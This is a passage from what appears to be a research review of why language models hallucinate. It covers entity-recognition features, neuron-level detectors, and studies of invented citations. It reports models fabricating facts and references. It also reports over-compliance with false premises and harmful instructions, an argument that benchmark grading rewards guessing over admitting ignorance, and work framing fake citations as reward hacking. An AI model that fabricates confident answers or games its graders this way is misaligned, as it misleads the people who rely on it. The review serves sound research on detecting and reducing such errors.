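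These features respond to small changes in a name. The known-entity feature is active on "Michael Jordan", while the unknown-entity feature is active on "Michael Joordan". Changing the song title "Yellow Submarine" to "Turquoise Submarine" has a similar effect. Ferrando and colleagues also tested the models on 283 songs released after their training data ended, and found more activity in the unknown-entity features and less in the known-entity ones.

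To test whether the model uses these signals, the researchers put 100 questions about unknown entities to the chat version of Gemma 2 while adding a chosen feature's pattern to its internal state. Boosting the unknown-entity feature in the 2-billion-parameter model raised refusals to almost 100% for every entity type. It could also make the model decline a question about a well-known basketball player. Refusals dropped sharply when the researchers changed the weights so that no part of the model could write the unknown-entity pattern to the internal state. Boosting the known-entity feature lowered refusals only slightly, though in one example the model went from declining to inventing an answer about Wilson Brown, a non-existent player.

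Ferrando and colleagues also boosted ten random features by the same amount as a control, which mattered because the added pattern was about twice as large as the state. The effects were weaker in the 9-billion-parameter Gemma and in Llama 3.1 8B. They also connect the signal to the three steps, since the unknown-entity feature reduces extracting heads' attention to the name. If the model fails to recognise the Space Needle, it could therefore be more likely to decline to answer and less able to retrieve "Seattle".

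Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic describe a related mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from 2024. They asked the model which sport Michael Jordan plays and asked the same about Michael Batkin, an invented person. In their attribution graphs, features that represent "can't answer" are active by default when a user asks a question. Features for familiar names suppress them, so the model answers "basketball" for Jordan. Batkin's name does little to suppress them, so the model declines to answer. When the researchers activated the features for a known answer, the model said that Batkin plays chess.

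On this account, a hallucination can happen when a model recognises a name well enough to switch off the default but lacks the fact the user wants. Lindsey and colleagues propose the same explanation for why the model attributes a paper to the wrong researcher. The Batkin experiment shows that switching off the default can cause a fabrication, but it used only a few prompts and gives no rate to compare with Gemma's.

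In both studies, recognition affects whether a model answers, but in different ways. In Claude, recognition seems to remove a refusal that would otherwise occur. In Gemma, an active signal for unfamiliar names had much more influence on refusals than the known-entity signal did. The difference may come from training, since developers teach chat models when to decline and may do so differently. In both cases the signal mainly affects whether the model answers or declines, and does not explain why it would give a particular answer, such as chess for Batkin's sport.

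### Neurons for particular names

If recognition matters so much, it would be useful to know where it begins. Yona, Barzilay and colleagues (2026), in *Friends and Grandmothers in Silico*, searched for "entity cells", single feed-forward neurons that respond to one entity. They are more specific than the H-neurons of Gao and colleagues, which are supposed to predict wrong answers whatever the subject. Yona and colleagues took 200 popular entities and seven models, and looked for the neuron that responded most strongly and consistently across different prompts about each entity. With z as a neuron's activation relative to its usual level, the score was:

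stability = (mean of z)² / (standard deviation of z)

For 99% of the entities, the top neuron in Qwen2.5-7B was in the first six of 28 layers. Yona and colleagues multiplied the activation of Barack Obama's neuron by −3, which reverses its contribution. A score for recall of facts about Obama fell from 1.0 to 0.123, while the score for Donald Trump was almost unchanged at 0.996. The neurons for 131 of the 200 entities passed this kind of test.

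They also tried the opposite, replacing a name with "X", as in "Who is the spouse of X?", setting the state at X to an average over many entities, and activating one entity's neuron there. They tested this on 109 questions where the model had the right answer among its top five words when given the real name. Activating the matching neuron put a right answer back in the top five for 63.3% of them, compared with 1.8% for the average state alone and 1.8% for a neuron for the wrong entity. However, they chose the best activation strength separately for each entity, which they acknowledge may inflate the result.

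The effect is much less common in other model families:

| Model | Entities that passed the suppression test, out of 200 | Of those, entities that passed the activation test |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 131 | 75 |
| OLMo-7B | 37 | 23 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 40 | 5 |
| Mistral-7B | 40 | 5 |
| OpenLLaMA-7B | 33 | 12 |

Of the two remaining models, the chat version of Qwen2.5-7B had the same top neuron as the base version for 190 entities, and the causal evidence in Qwen3-8B was weaker. OLMo had a slightly higher success rate than Qwen2.5 on the activation test, but suppressing one OLMo neuron also harmed recall of facts about the comparison entity.

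It is also unclear how closely these neurons track a single entity. Yona and colleagues found the same neuron for "FBI" and its full name, and for "Paris" in several scripts, so it must respond to more than spelling. But their list of neurons for Qwen2.5-7B assigns one neuron to both Madrid and Atlético de Madrid, another to Troy and Helen of Troy, and a third to Japan and the Empire of Japan. The two names in each pair end in the same word, and the researchers took their measurements at that word. A neuron that responds to a shared last word could lead the model to treat an unfamiliar entity as a familiar one, though nobody has shown that these neurons cause fabrications in this way. The experiments measured how likely the right answer was but did not count the false answers that replaced it.

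### What a model retrieves for an invented name

In *Contrastive Projection*, Tuomi (2026) examined what a model has available when it makes up an answer. Tuomi gave Phi-2, a 2.7-billion-parameter model, matching sentences about real and fictional people. The model completed a sentence about Nikola Tesla with "Tesla coil" and one about the fictional Ludvig von Vogelkirche, "born in 1859", with "first practical electric motor", which sounds just as specific.

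Tuomi subtracted one internal state from the other and applied the logit lens to the difference. This removes what the two prompts share, such as the expectation of an invention. At layer 28, the Tesla side gave words like "alternating" and "electric", while the Vogelkirche side gave "Vog", "von" and other fragments of the name. He found the same contrast with Halvard Kessler, a made-up name with as many tokens as the real one. The made-up electric motor therefore probably came from the rest of the sentence, which has to be completed with an invention by someone born in the nineteenth century.

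Mountains gave a similar result. Phi-2 gave Mount Cook its real height of 3,724 metres and the fictional Mount Silverhorn about 2,800 metres. Its uncertainty about the next word was almost the same for both (2.14 and 2.36), so here it was little help in telling them apart. The difference in internal states yielded "volcano" and "climbers" for Mount Cook but only typical numbers for Silverhorn.

This fits the idea of failed enrichment, in which the model retrieves nothing about the name and fills the gap with something typical of the context. But Tuomi selected his examples from several hundred readings, and for the invented names he read the internal states without changing them. He also warns that information can be present without appearing in the logit lens. So these cases illustrate the recall account but can't show how often it holds.

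### What the account predicts for other fabrications

If the recall account holds beyond named entities, a model should fabricate when it lacks the knowledge it needs, or when it answers because it recognises something. Missing knowledge and false recognition give the clearest predictions for other tasks. The predictions are less clear for associated errors and failures of selection, because in those cases the model may recognise the name correctly and have the right answer available.

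For invented entities, the prediction is that a model will usually decline to answer questions about a completely unfamiliar name and will answer more often when the name resembles a real one. Strengthening the known-entity signal should produce more fabrications, and weakening it should produce fewer. For citations, wrong details should be most common for little-known papers. A famous author's name might also increase errors by making the model more likely to make up a title. Since the model usually chooses which paper to cite, the signal would have to work on names the model has just written as well as on names in the question.

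Composition failures are a harder test, because the model has learned both facts. The account would have to show that the model either fails to recognise the bridge entity internally or recognises it and then selects the wrong attribute.

For reasoning errors, it is unclear what a recognition signal would respond to, since a calculation such as 17 × 24 contains no named entity to enrich with stored facts. A model might still process a familiar-looking calculation as if its answer were stored, in which case a signal like the one for known names should be active before the mistake. If the model makes the same mistake without such a signal, and multiplies correctly when given only the multiplication, the recall account does not explain the error.

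## Neurons said to mark hallucination in general

The known-entity signal applies only to names, but Gao and colleagues claim that fewer than 0.1% of a model's feed-forward neurons can predict whether its answer is false, whatever the subject. They found these neurons using trivia questions and named them H-neurons (hallucination-associated neurons). If they are right, studying trivia could reveal a good deal about other kinds of fabrication. Three later studies tested parts of the claim, with mixed results.

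### Selecting the neurons

The researchers sampled ten answers from the model for each question in TriviaQA, a large set of general-knowledge questions. They kept 1,000 questions that it got right every time and 1,000 that it got wrong every time without declining to answer. GPT-4o then marked the tokens that contained the answer itself, such as "Canberra" in "The capital is Canberra".

They computed each neuron's CETT score, its contribution relative to the layer's total output, at every token. For each response, they averaged each neuron's scores over the answer tokens and, separately, over the remaining tokens.

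Next they trained a logistic regression, which estimates the chance that a list comes from a false answer:

P(false answer) = σ(θ · x)

Here x is the list of scores, θ holds one weight per neuron, and σ converts the weighted total into a number between 0 and 1. The answer tokens of wrong responses counted as positive examples. Correct answers and the filler words in all responses counted as negative, so a neuron that is active for correct and wrong answers alike should get little weight. The penalty that keeps the list of neurons short is λ times the sum of the absolute weights. The neurons left with positive weights are the H-neurons.

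A larger λ leaves fewer neurons. Gao and colleagues chose the value that gave the highest sum of the classifier's accuracy on new answers and the model's accuracy on TriviaQA with the selected neurons silenced. Including the TriviaQA score helps avoid selecting neurons that the model needs for ordinary work. But it also means that if the model still does well on TriviaQA without its H-neurons, this is partly because of how the researchers chose them.

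### Results on four sets of questions

Gao and colleagues tested the classifiers on new TriviaQA questions, questions people had typed into Google (NQ), biomedical questions (BioASQ) and questions about invented entities such as volor pri octacap. The table gives accuracy in percent, with the result for the same number of randomly chosen neurons in brackets. The tests had equal numbers of true and false answers, so guessing gives about 50%.

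| Model | Neurons kept | TriviaQA | NQ | BioASQ | Invented entities |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B-v0.3 | 0.035% | 78.4 (61.7) | 71.5 (56.1) | 75.5 (59.4) | 91.1 (80.9) |
| Mistral-Small-3.1-24B | 0.001% | 81.0 (61.1) | 71.3 (56.8) | 69.5 (52.8) | 86.6 (57.4) |
| Gemma-3-4B | 0.010% | 76.9 (62.0) | 70.7 (59.7) | 71.0 (56.0) | 71.9 (56.9) |
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.018% | 83.6 (65.2) | 68.6 (58.5) | 72.0 (61.8) | 95.9 (58.2) |
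| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.002% | 70.1 (56.1) | 63.3 (53.0) | 66.0 (52.9) | 43.1 (50.6) |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.001% | 82.7 (68.4) | 67.2 (58.9) | 74.3 (66.9) | 96.7 (69.6) |

On the three sets about real things, H-neurons beat random neurons in every model, by 7 to 20 percentage points. This is good evidence that the signal carries over from trivia to other short factual questions. But all four sets consist of short questions, so they don't test whether the neurons also predict false references or errors in reasoning.

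The results for invented entities are less consistent. In Mistral-7B, a classifier using random neurons already scores 80.9%. The correct response to a question about a non-existent medicine is presumably to say that it is unfamiliar, so the classifier may only need to distinguish an answer from a refusal. The two are worded differently, and the roughly 160 neurons used for this model may be enough to separate them even when chosen at random. In Llama-3.1-8B, the H-neurons score 43.1%, which is worse than both guessing and random neurons. This contradicts Gao and colleagues' claim that H-neurons do better than random ones in every setting. The classifier for that model uses only about nine neurons, which may make it less reliable.

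### Scaling and over-compliance

Gao and colleagues suggest that H-neurons represent "over-compliance", a tendency to give users what they ask for even when the answer is false or unsafe. On this view, a model that invents a manufacturer for volor pri octacap is complying with the request for a name. If so, changing the neurons should also affect other kinds of compliance.

To test this, Gao and colleagues scaled the neurons and measured how often the models did four things: accept a false premise, such as that cats have feathers; follow a misleading passage; drop a correct answer after the user wrote "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?"; and obey a harmful instruction. Compliance generally rose with the scaling factor. The average slope was about 3.0 for the three smaller models and 2.4 for the three larger ones. If these are percentage points per unit, tripling the neurons instead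 of silencing them raises compliance by about 7 to 9 points. The rise was uneven, and Gemma-3-4B eventually became less likely to drop correct answers as the factor increased.

This supports a link between the neurons and compliance, but the paper reports no control that scaled randomly chosen neurons. Tripling the activations of other neurons might also have made the models easier to mislead. Chen and colleagues included such a control in their work on neurons linked to particular citation fields.

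The four tests also provide little evidence about false answers to ordinary questions. Only the test with false premises clearly prompts the model to make something up. A model that follows a misleading passage is using a source the user supplied, and a model that follows a harmful instruction can give accurate information.

It is also unclear why this selection method would pick out neurons for over-compliance. The model answered all 2,000 questions, right or wrong, so a neuron that only tracks willingness to answer would not separate the two groups. The over-compliance account needs a further assumption, perhaps that a model needs a stronger push to answer when it lacks the fact. That would fit Lindsey and colleagues' finding that Claude refuses by default and answers only when something overrides the refusal. The scaling experiments do not test this assumption.

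### Six domains, mostly without fabrication

Vaddi and Vaddi (2026), in *Do Hallucination Neurons Generalize?*, repeated the selection separately in six domains, using five models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. They then tested each domain's classifier on all six. The average AUROC was 0.783 within a domain and 0.563 across domains. It dropped in all five models, and the size of the drop ranged from 0.160 in Llama-3.1-8B to 0.294 in Phi-3.5-mini. Vaddi and Vaddi conclude that hallucination has no universal neural signature.

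The table shows the tasks, with the average AUROC for classifiers trained on the same task and for those trained on trivia.

| Domain | Task | Possible answers | Trained on the same task | Trained on trivia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Answer trivia questions | Any text | 0.861 | 0.861 |
| Law | Identify what a court held | Five options | 0.796 | 0.582 |
| Finance | Classify the sentiment of a statement | Three labels | 0.811 | 0.617 |
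| Science | Answer school science questions | Four options | 0.802 | 0.604 |
| Morality | Judge everyday behaviour | Two labels | 0.846 | 0.634 |
| Code | Say whether code has a security flaw | Two labels | 0.585 | 0.510 |

In five of the six domains, the model picks an answer from a fixed list. If it labels a neutral company announcement "positive", it has misclassified the announcement but has not made anything up. It is debatable whether a wrong moral judgement is a false statement of fact. The science questions are a fairer test, because a wrong choice usually amounts to a false factual claim. The trivia classifiers scored 0.604 on them, only slightly better than chance.

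A fixed list can also give the classifier a shortcut. If a model says "yes" too often when asked whether code has a flaw, a classifier could predict its errors by detecting "yes". If the same model says "no" too often about moral questions, that classifier would rank those answers the wrong way round. This might explain why the code classifier for Nemotron-4B scored 0.210 on moral questions, far below chance. Vaddi and Vaddi instead suggest that the same neurons play opposite roles in the two domains, but they did not test the simpler explanation.

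Similarly, they attribute the relatively good transfer between law and science (0.698 and 0.722) to shared logical reasoning. But law and science are the only two multiple-choice tasks, so the shared format could also explain the transfer.

Results from medicine suggest that the type of question matters a lot. In *Readable but Not Controllable*, Vankadaru, Matthews and colleagues (2026) trained neuron classifiers on four sets of medical questions, again with four models. Two sets contain multiple-choice exam questions, and the other two contain questions about what a research abstract shows, mostly with yes-or-no answers. Averaged over the models, the AUROC is 0.77 when training and test questions come from the same set, 0.67 when they come from different sets of the same type, and 0.55 when they come from sets of different types. Although all the questions are medical, the last figure is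 about as low as the one Vaddi and Vaddi found across domains.

Some individual results in the six-domain study are also unreliable. For Llama-3.1-8B, the moral test had only 26 answers, and the classifier trained on trivia scored higher on them (0.876) than the one trained on moral questions (0.805).

Finally, Vaddi and Vaddi leave out CETT's division by the layer's total output, so a neuron's score can rise just because the whole layer is more active. This probably doesn't explain the drop in AUROC. When Vankadaru and colleagues compared the full CETT score with raw activations, the AUROC usually differed by no more than about 0.003. But they used a mixture of all four medical sets, and the division could matter more when a classifier is applied to a new task.

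Vaddi and Vaddi therefore provide good evidence that no neurons mark every kind of wrong output. Their results are compatible with those of Gao and colleagues on short factual questions, but do not show how trivia neurons would perform on other fabrications.

### Many neurons carry the same information

Even among short factual questions, it is unclear whether the selected neurons are special. If two neurons carry almost the same information, the penalty tends to keep one and set the other's weight to zero, and which one it keeps can depend on chance details of the training data.

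Cavus, Sabu and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them*, propose five checks for this kind of problem. They look for unselected neurons that behave like the selected ones, repeat the selection on resampled data, compare it with one made under a different penalty, scale random neurons as a control, and look for overlap across datasets and models. They applied the checks to Gemma 3 4B and its medical version, MedGemma 4B, using TriviaQA, BioASQ and NQ.

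Detection worked in all six combinations of model and dataset. In Gemma, classifiers using four to nine neurons each had an AUROC of 0.811 on TriviaQA, 0.974 on BioASQ and 0.628 on NQ. Cavus and colleagues write that some of their results exceed the original ones, but they compare AUROC with accuracy, which is not a fair comparison. They also counted refusals as wrong answers, so their classifiers may partly detect refusals, which are close to the opposite of over-compliance.

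The choice of neurons was much less stable than detection. Of 22 selections across the three datasets, 19 had a correlation above 0.7 with at least one unselected neuron. But Gemma has 348,160 feed-forward neurons, so many ordinary neurons may also be that closely correlated with another, and Cavus and colleagues don't report how many are. Repeating the selection gave stronger evidence. When they resampled the TriviaQA data, two of the resulting lists shared on average 47% of the neurons that appeared in either. When they used a penalty that spreads weight over similar neurons, only one of the ten TriviaQA neurons stayed in the top ten.

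The neurons selected on TriviaQA and BioASQ had four in common, far more than chance would predict. TriviaQA and NQ shared one, and BioASQ and NQ shared none. Yet the NQ classifier reached 0.809 on BioASQ, and the TriviaQA classifier reached 0.868. A detector can work on a new dataset even if selecting neurons on that dataset would give a completely different set. This suggests that the useful information is spread over many neurons, and that each selection picks out a few of them.

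Vankadaru and colleagues tested this by comparing the best neurons in a layer with random ones from the same layer. The best neurons outperformed the random ones mainly in groups of fewer than about 50. By about 300 neurons, the two kinds of group performed equally well. This may explain why H-neurons did so much better than random neurons in the original tests, where Gao and colleagues used the same number of each, about 35 for Gemma-3-4B and nine for Llama-3.1-8B.

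But the four medical question sets differ greatly in difficulty, which weakens the medical result. Meditron-7B's share of wrong answers ranges from 4.7% to 74.2% across the sets. Based on the published counts, a detector that only recognised which set a question came from would have an AUROC of 0.77 for this model, close to the 0.796 that Vankadaru and colleagues report. For Llama-3.1-8B, the same detector would reach only 0.67, compared with a reported 0.863. Random neurons may therefore be detecting the type of question as well as signs of error, especially in Meditron.

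### What silencing does to the answers

If H-neurons promote hallucination, silencing them should reduce the number of false answers. Cavus and colleagues measured the share of correct answers instead, and it fell slightly:

| Model and questions | No change | Selected neurons silenced | Selected neurons doubled | Random-neuron control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B, TriviaQA | 49.6% | 47.2% | 49.0% | 48.2% |
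| MedGemma 4B, BioASQ | 48.6% | 47.7% | 46.7% | 50.4% |

They treat this as evidence that the neurons have a causal effect. At first sight, though, the effect is in the wrong direction, since one might expect silencing neurons that cause errors to raise accuracy.

The over-compliance account could explain the fall. If silencing the neurons makes a model more cautious, it will decline some questions it would otherwise have answered correctly. Refusals count as wrong, so accuracy falls even if the model also gives fewer false answers. But doubling the neurons should then make the model answer more often and perhaps raise its accuracy. Instead, accuracy fell slightly in Gemma and by 1.9 points in MedGemma. The simplest explanation is that changing the neurons in either direction disrupts the model a little. Cavus and colleagues acknowledge that they did not rule out a general loss of ability.

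The effects are also small compared with the control. In Gemma, silencing the selected neurons lowered accuracy by only 1 point more than silencing random ones. In MedGemma, silencing random neurons raised accuracy by 1.8 points, twice the size of the change from silencing the selected ones. The reported significance tests compare the silenced model with the unchanged one, so they do not show that the selected neurons matter more than random ones.

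The other two studies found no clear effect on errors. Vaddi and Vaddi silenced the selected neurons in three models, and the share of wrong answers changed by only 0.19 percentage points. Vankadaru and colleagues compared targeted changes with controls in 16 combinations of model and dataset and found no statistically significant differences after correcting for the number of tests. Some of those combinations had fewer than 50 wrong answers, too few to reveal a small effect.

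H-neurons may influence compliance without much affecting factual errors. To find out, researchers would need to count correct answers, false answers and refusals separately. A drop in false answers with an equal rise in refusals would support the over-compliance account.

### Why training may reward guessing

The over-compliance account builds on a theory by Kalai and colleagues, which covers both of the main stages of training. In the first stage, a model learns to imitate a huge body of text. Kalai and colleagues show that producing valid text is at least as hard, in a certain sense, as telling valid text from errors. They do this by turning a language model into a classifier that calls a statement valid if the model gives it a high enough probability. If the classifier often makes mistakes, the model must produce errors too:

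error rate ≥ 2 × (misclassification rate) − (valid answers / wrong answers) − δ

The ratio is the number of valid answers to a question divided by the number of wrong ones. For a birthday, it is 2/364, because the correct date and "I don't know" are both valid. The last term, δ, measures the mismatch between the model's probabilities and the training text, and it should be small after the first stage. If the classifier misjudges 10% of birthday statements, the model should give wrong birthdays at least about 19% of the time, minus δ.

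Later training could teach the model to admit when it doesn't know, but Kalai and colleagues argue that common tests discourage this. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined mark each answer as right or wrong and give no credit for "I don't know". If a model has a 30% chance of getting a date right, a guess scores 0.3 points on average and a refusal scores nothing, so developers who train for high scores tend to encourage guessing.

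The proposed remedy is to state a confidence threshold t in the question and subtract t/(1 − t) points for each wrong answer. With a threshold of 90%, a wrong answer loses 9 points, so the same guess now loses 6 points on average (0.3 − 0.7 × 9). Answering raises the expected score only when the model is more than 90% sure. The argument makes the incentive clear, but the review of benchmarks does not measure how much the grading changes what models do.

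Gao and colleagues cite the theory when they trace H-neurons to the first stage of training. They applied their classifiers to the six models as they were before later training, and the classifiers still predicted errors better than chance on TriviaQA, NQ and BioASQ. In most models, later training also changed the H-neurons less than other neurons. These results fit the part of the theory about imitating text. They do not directly support the part about grading, which concerns later training, although later training could still affect how a model uses these neurons by changing other parts of the model.

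The theory does not predict that all fabrications will involve the same set of neurons. Kalai and colleagues point out that their analysis does not depend on the transformer design, so it can't be used to identify which parts of a transformer produce an error. The same training also teaches a model French grammar and chess openings, and the model doesn't have to use the same neurons for both.

The theory also treats errors on rule-governed questions separately from those on birthdays. Asked ten times how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK", DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3 each time. The correct answer is one. One difficulty is that the model receives the word in pieces instead of single letters. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, counted correctly by spelling the word out. Scoring may reward guessing over admitting ignorance on both kinds of question, but the model could arrive at a wrong letter count and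 a made-up birthday in entirely different ways.

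## Studies of invented citations

A model that lists papers on a topic has to choose a work and then write its authors, title, venue and year. Only the second step resembles a recall question, and it also requires the fields to fit together. Niimi gives a marketing example in which GPT-4.1 produced a 2010 article titled "RFM and CLV: Using Customer Data for Improved Decision Making". No such article exists, but much of the reference comes from different real works. The journal is real, two of the surnames appear on a 2007 paper, and the title begins like that of a 2005 paper by three other people.

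*CiteAudit* distinguishes three kinds of incorrect titles: a real title with a technical term swapped, a real title reworded, and a made-up title that fits the topic. The first two suggest that the model has some memory of a real paper, while the third may involve none.

### Accuracy by field

Chen and colleagues asked nine open models for references on 50 computer-science topics, in lists of 5, 10 or 15 and in eight citation styles. They collected about 108,000 references, or 12,000 per model. Each had five fields: title, authors, venue, year and DOI (a permanent identifier for a publication). They looked up each reference in the OpenAlex catalogue, starting from the DOI if there was one and otherwise from the title. The later web search can confirm that a paper missing from the catalogue is real, but it can't detect a false reference that passed the lookup.

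The table gives the percentage correct for six of the models when they had to list 15 references.

| Model | Authors | Venue | Title | Year | DOI | Whole reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 13.1 | 38.6 | 40.2 | 40.6 | 53.5 | 8.0 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 7.1 | 23.0 | 29.1 | 27.4 | 20.0 | 2.9 |
| Qwen3-30B | 9.1 | 25.9 | 34.4 | 33.8 | 20.2 | 3.1 |
| Mistral-Small-24B | 8.2 | 25.5 | 34.1 | 33.6 | 20.4 | 1.9 |
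| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen2.5-32B | 13.3 | 29.2 | 35.8 | 36.5 | 18.8 | 3.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen2.5-14B | 3.4 | 12.5 | 10.9 | 21.5 | 6.4 | 0.4 |

The author field was the least accurate in all nine models. Citation style made no measurable difference. The first two references in a list were more accurate than later ones, which suggests that models first list the works they have memorized best.

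Errors in different fields of a reference tend to occur together. If the five fields of a Qwen2.5-32B reference were right or wrong independently, all five would be right about 0.4% of the time (0.131 × 0.386 × 0.402 × 0.406 × 0.535). In fact, all five are right 8.0% of the time, and about 61% of the references with correct authors are correct in every field. The marking scheme explains part of this, since a work that doesn't exist has no correct authors or venue. But the pattern also fits the idea that a model has memorized either most of a record or very little of it.

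The low score for authors may partly reflect the length of author lists. A year is one number, but an author list can have six names, and one mistake can make the whole list wrong. If a model got each name right 75% of the time, independently, it would get all six right 18% of the time. So authors could be the worst field even if the model recalled names in the same way as everything else.

Oddly, Qwen2.5-32B got more DOIs right than titles. Chen and colleagues suggest that the model has memorised an unusual number of identifiers. Another possibility is that it sometimes gives the DOI of a different real paper, which might pass as correct because the lookup starts with the DOI.

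Newer models do better, but they still often identify a real paper and get its details wrong. For *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models* (2026), Topaz, Zhang and colleagues removed one reference from each of 69 biomedical passages and asked models to supply it without searching the web. When a model named a real paper with a working identifier, the journal was right 97.1% of the time and the year 95.8%, but the author list only 51.7%. In the incorrect lists, the first author was usually right and the others were invented.

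The two abilities also vary separately between models. Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 named a real paper with a working identifier in 77.6% and 76.6% of responses, so they would score about the same on a benchmark that checked only whether the work exists. Within those references, however, Opus got the authors right 78.7% of the time and Sonnet only 28.7%.

### Memorisation of references

Niimi offers an explanation for part of this pattern. Heavily cited papers appear more often in training data, so a model should remember them better. Titles and first authors' names also appear in many kinds of text, whereas full author lists and page numbers rarely appear outside bibliographies.

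To test this, Niimi compared the 100 references from GPT-4.1 with the papers' citation counts on Google Scholar. For references that matched a real paper, he measured how similar the generated record was to the true one. Similarity rose with the logarithm of the citation count (a correlation of 0.75). Among partly wrong references, titles and first authors improved first as citations increased, while co-authors and journals became more reliable only above about 1,000 citations. This is consistent with Topaz and colleagues' finding of invented co-authors.

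Niimi also proposes that the model begins to shift from making up details to recalling them once a paper has about 90 citations, and that it reproduces references almost exactly above about 1,200. The second threshold is weak because it comes from the least-cited paper in a group of near-perfect references, which had 1,248 citations, yet GPT-4.1 gave the wrong year, venue and last author for a paper with 12,218.

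His result for years is probably an artefact of the prompt. He found no relation between a paper's citation count and whether the model gave the correct year, and infers that the model guesses a typical year for the topic. But the prompt asked for "recent" papers, and its sample entry was dated 2023. In all four errors he analyses in detail, the model wrote 2023 for papers published between 2020 and 2022. Years were much more accurate in the biomedical study, and about as accurate as titles in the work of Chen and colleagues.

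Some errors look more like mixed-up memories than missing ones. Ian Goodfellow and colleagues published "Generative adversarial nets" in 2014 and "Generative adversarial networks" in 2020. GPT-4.1 credited them with "Generative Adversarial Nets: A Review and New Perspectives", which combines their title with the phrasing of a survey. Niimi compares this to a network that stores similar patterns too close together and retrieves a blend. He presents this as an analogy and did not examine the model's internal states.

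### Does each field have its own error signal?

Chen and colleagues fed finished references back into Qwen2.5-32B, the most accurate model they tested, with a marker around each field. They then trained probes to detect errors in each field from the model's internal states at that field's tokens. The probes had AUROCs of 0.81 to 0.92 on the field they were trained on, but only 0.46 to 0.59 on other fields, which is close to guessing. The researchers conclude that the model represents errors in each field separately.

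Poor transfer is weaker evidence for this than it may seem. A title consists of ordinary words, a year of digits and an author list of names, so the internal states differ greatly between fields whether or not the reference is true. A probe trained on titles may rely on features of titles and miss a weaker signal that all the fields share. Researchers could test for a shared signal by training one probe on four fields and trying it on the fifth.

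The probes work well even in early layers, which is another reason to doubt that they detect recall. The author probe's AUROC was lowest at layer 8, where it was already 0.892, and peaked at 0.935 at layer 46. The year probe did best at layer 2. In early layers, the model's state still mostly reflects the current token and the text just before it. The author probe may therefore have learnt that some names usually appear in real references, without detecting whether the model recalled this particular author list.

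Splitting the data by topic only partly prevents this. The topics include both vision transformers and self-supervised learning for vision, so the same famous papers and researchers could easily appear on both sides of the split. A classifier given only the text of the references would show how much these cues explain, but Chen and colleagues report no such comparison.

Errors in different fields tend to occur together, so a probe that detected unfamiliar works should do fairly well on every field. The probes' failure to transfer between fields suggests that they rely mostly on signals specific to each field, though the model may still have a general signal for unfamiliar works.

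The result also depends on the model. When Chen and colleagues repeated the test on Mistral-Small-24B, probes transferred noticeably better between citation fields, and the paper acknowledges that the fields are less separate in that model. Both models wrote only about computer science.

### Silencing and amplifying neurons for each field

The same researchers then searched for neurons whose CETT scores predicted errors in each field. They repeated the selection on 20 random halves of the data and kept neurons that were selected more than 60% of the time and had positive weights. When they shuffled the labels, no neuron met these criteria. This procedure is more careful than the single selection Gao and colleagues used for H-neurons, so its results are less likely to reflect chance details of the data.

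To test whether the neurons affect errors, Chen and colleagues changed them while the model wrote new references. The table gives the percentage accuracy of the field that each group of neurons was meant to affect.

| Field | Neurons | No change | Silenced | Multiplied by 4 | Random neurons silenced |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Title | 224 | 76.3 | 82.8 | 4.7 | 59.9 |
| Authors | 78 | 17.5 | 23.7 | 8.5 | 15.3 |
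| Year | 129 | 48.5 | 46.5 | 27.7 | 40.8 |
| Venue | 51 | 41.2 | 35.1 | 31.6 | 35.2 |
| DOI | 30 | 54.6 | 55.2 | 38.1 | 49.1 |

Silencing raised accuracy by about 6 points for titles and authors, barely changed it for DOIs, and lowered it for years and venues. The test used two styles, ten topics and five references per prompt, or about 100 references per condition. The gain for authors therefore means about six more references had correct authors, which could easily be chance.

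Silencing the selected neurons gave better results than silencing random ones in four fields and the same results for venues. The reported p-value is 0.062. Without the tie, the test has only four pairs, so its lowest possible p-value is 1 in 16, or 0.0625. It could not have reached the usual 0.05 threshold, however large the effect.

The comparison also depends on a strange control. Silencing random neurons lowered title accuracy by 16.4 points, although the largest selected group has only 224 of the model's 1.77 million neurons. When Cavus and colleagues silenced a handful of random neurons in smaller models, accuracy changed by less than 2 points. If the random set included a few important neurons, the selected ones would look better by comparison than they should.

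Chen and colleagues regard amplification as their clearest evidence, because it lowered the accuracy of the target field in all five cases (p = 0.031), but they did not amplify random neurons for comparison. Multiplying the title neurons by 4 reduced author accuracy to zero and DOI accuracy to 2.4%, so it damaged the whole reference. The output still had the correct format, but this doesn't rule out a general loss of ability.

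Other interventions also affected fields they did not target. Silencing the title neurons raised year accuracy by 6 points, whereas silencing the year neurons lowered it by 2. Multiplying the DOI neurons by 4 raised author accuracy to 23.7%, the same level as silencing the author neurons. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the fields seem to share part of their mechanism. With so few references, some of these changes may be noise, as may the gains for titles and authors.

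Another explanation is that the intervention changes which works the model cites, since the model wrote new references each time. If silencing the title neurons made it choose more famous papers, both titles and years would become more accurate, even if it was no better at describing a given paper. Researchers could separate the two effects by supplying a real title and asking only for the authors, with and without the intervention. That would also make the task ordinary entity recall, where Geva and colleagues' methods apply.

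### Detectors trained on other tasks

Chen and colleagues assert that tools for short factual questions can't be applied directly to references with several fields, but they don't test this. They compare one citation field with another and never apply a detector trained on trivia to their references. They borrow CETT from Gao and colleagues but select new neurons, and they don't report how many of these are also H-neurons.

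*Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) reports a closer test, in which the researchers applied a truthfulness probe trained on another task to the internal states at layer 14, averaged over each citation's tokens. The probe's AUROC was 0.434, which they could not distinguish from that of a probe that used no labels. A probe trained on citations did detect fabricated ones. To check whether it was merely detecting hard questions, the researchers trained another probe to predict their measure of difficulty, but that probe reached only 0.522.

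This is evidence against a single signal for false statements that any probe would find. As with the transfer between fields, though, one probe's failure to transfer does not show that the two kinds of error have different causes. Averaging over a whole citation may also hide a signal that appears only at the first wrong name. Later work trained probes on long answers that include citations, which gives another way to test transfer.

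### The paper Karpathy did not write

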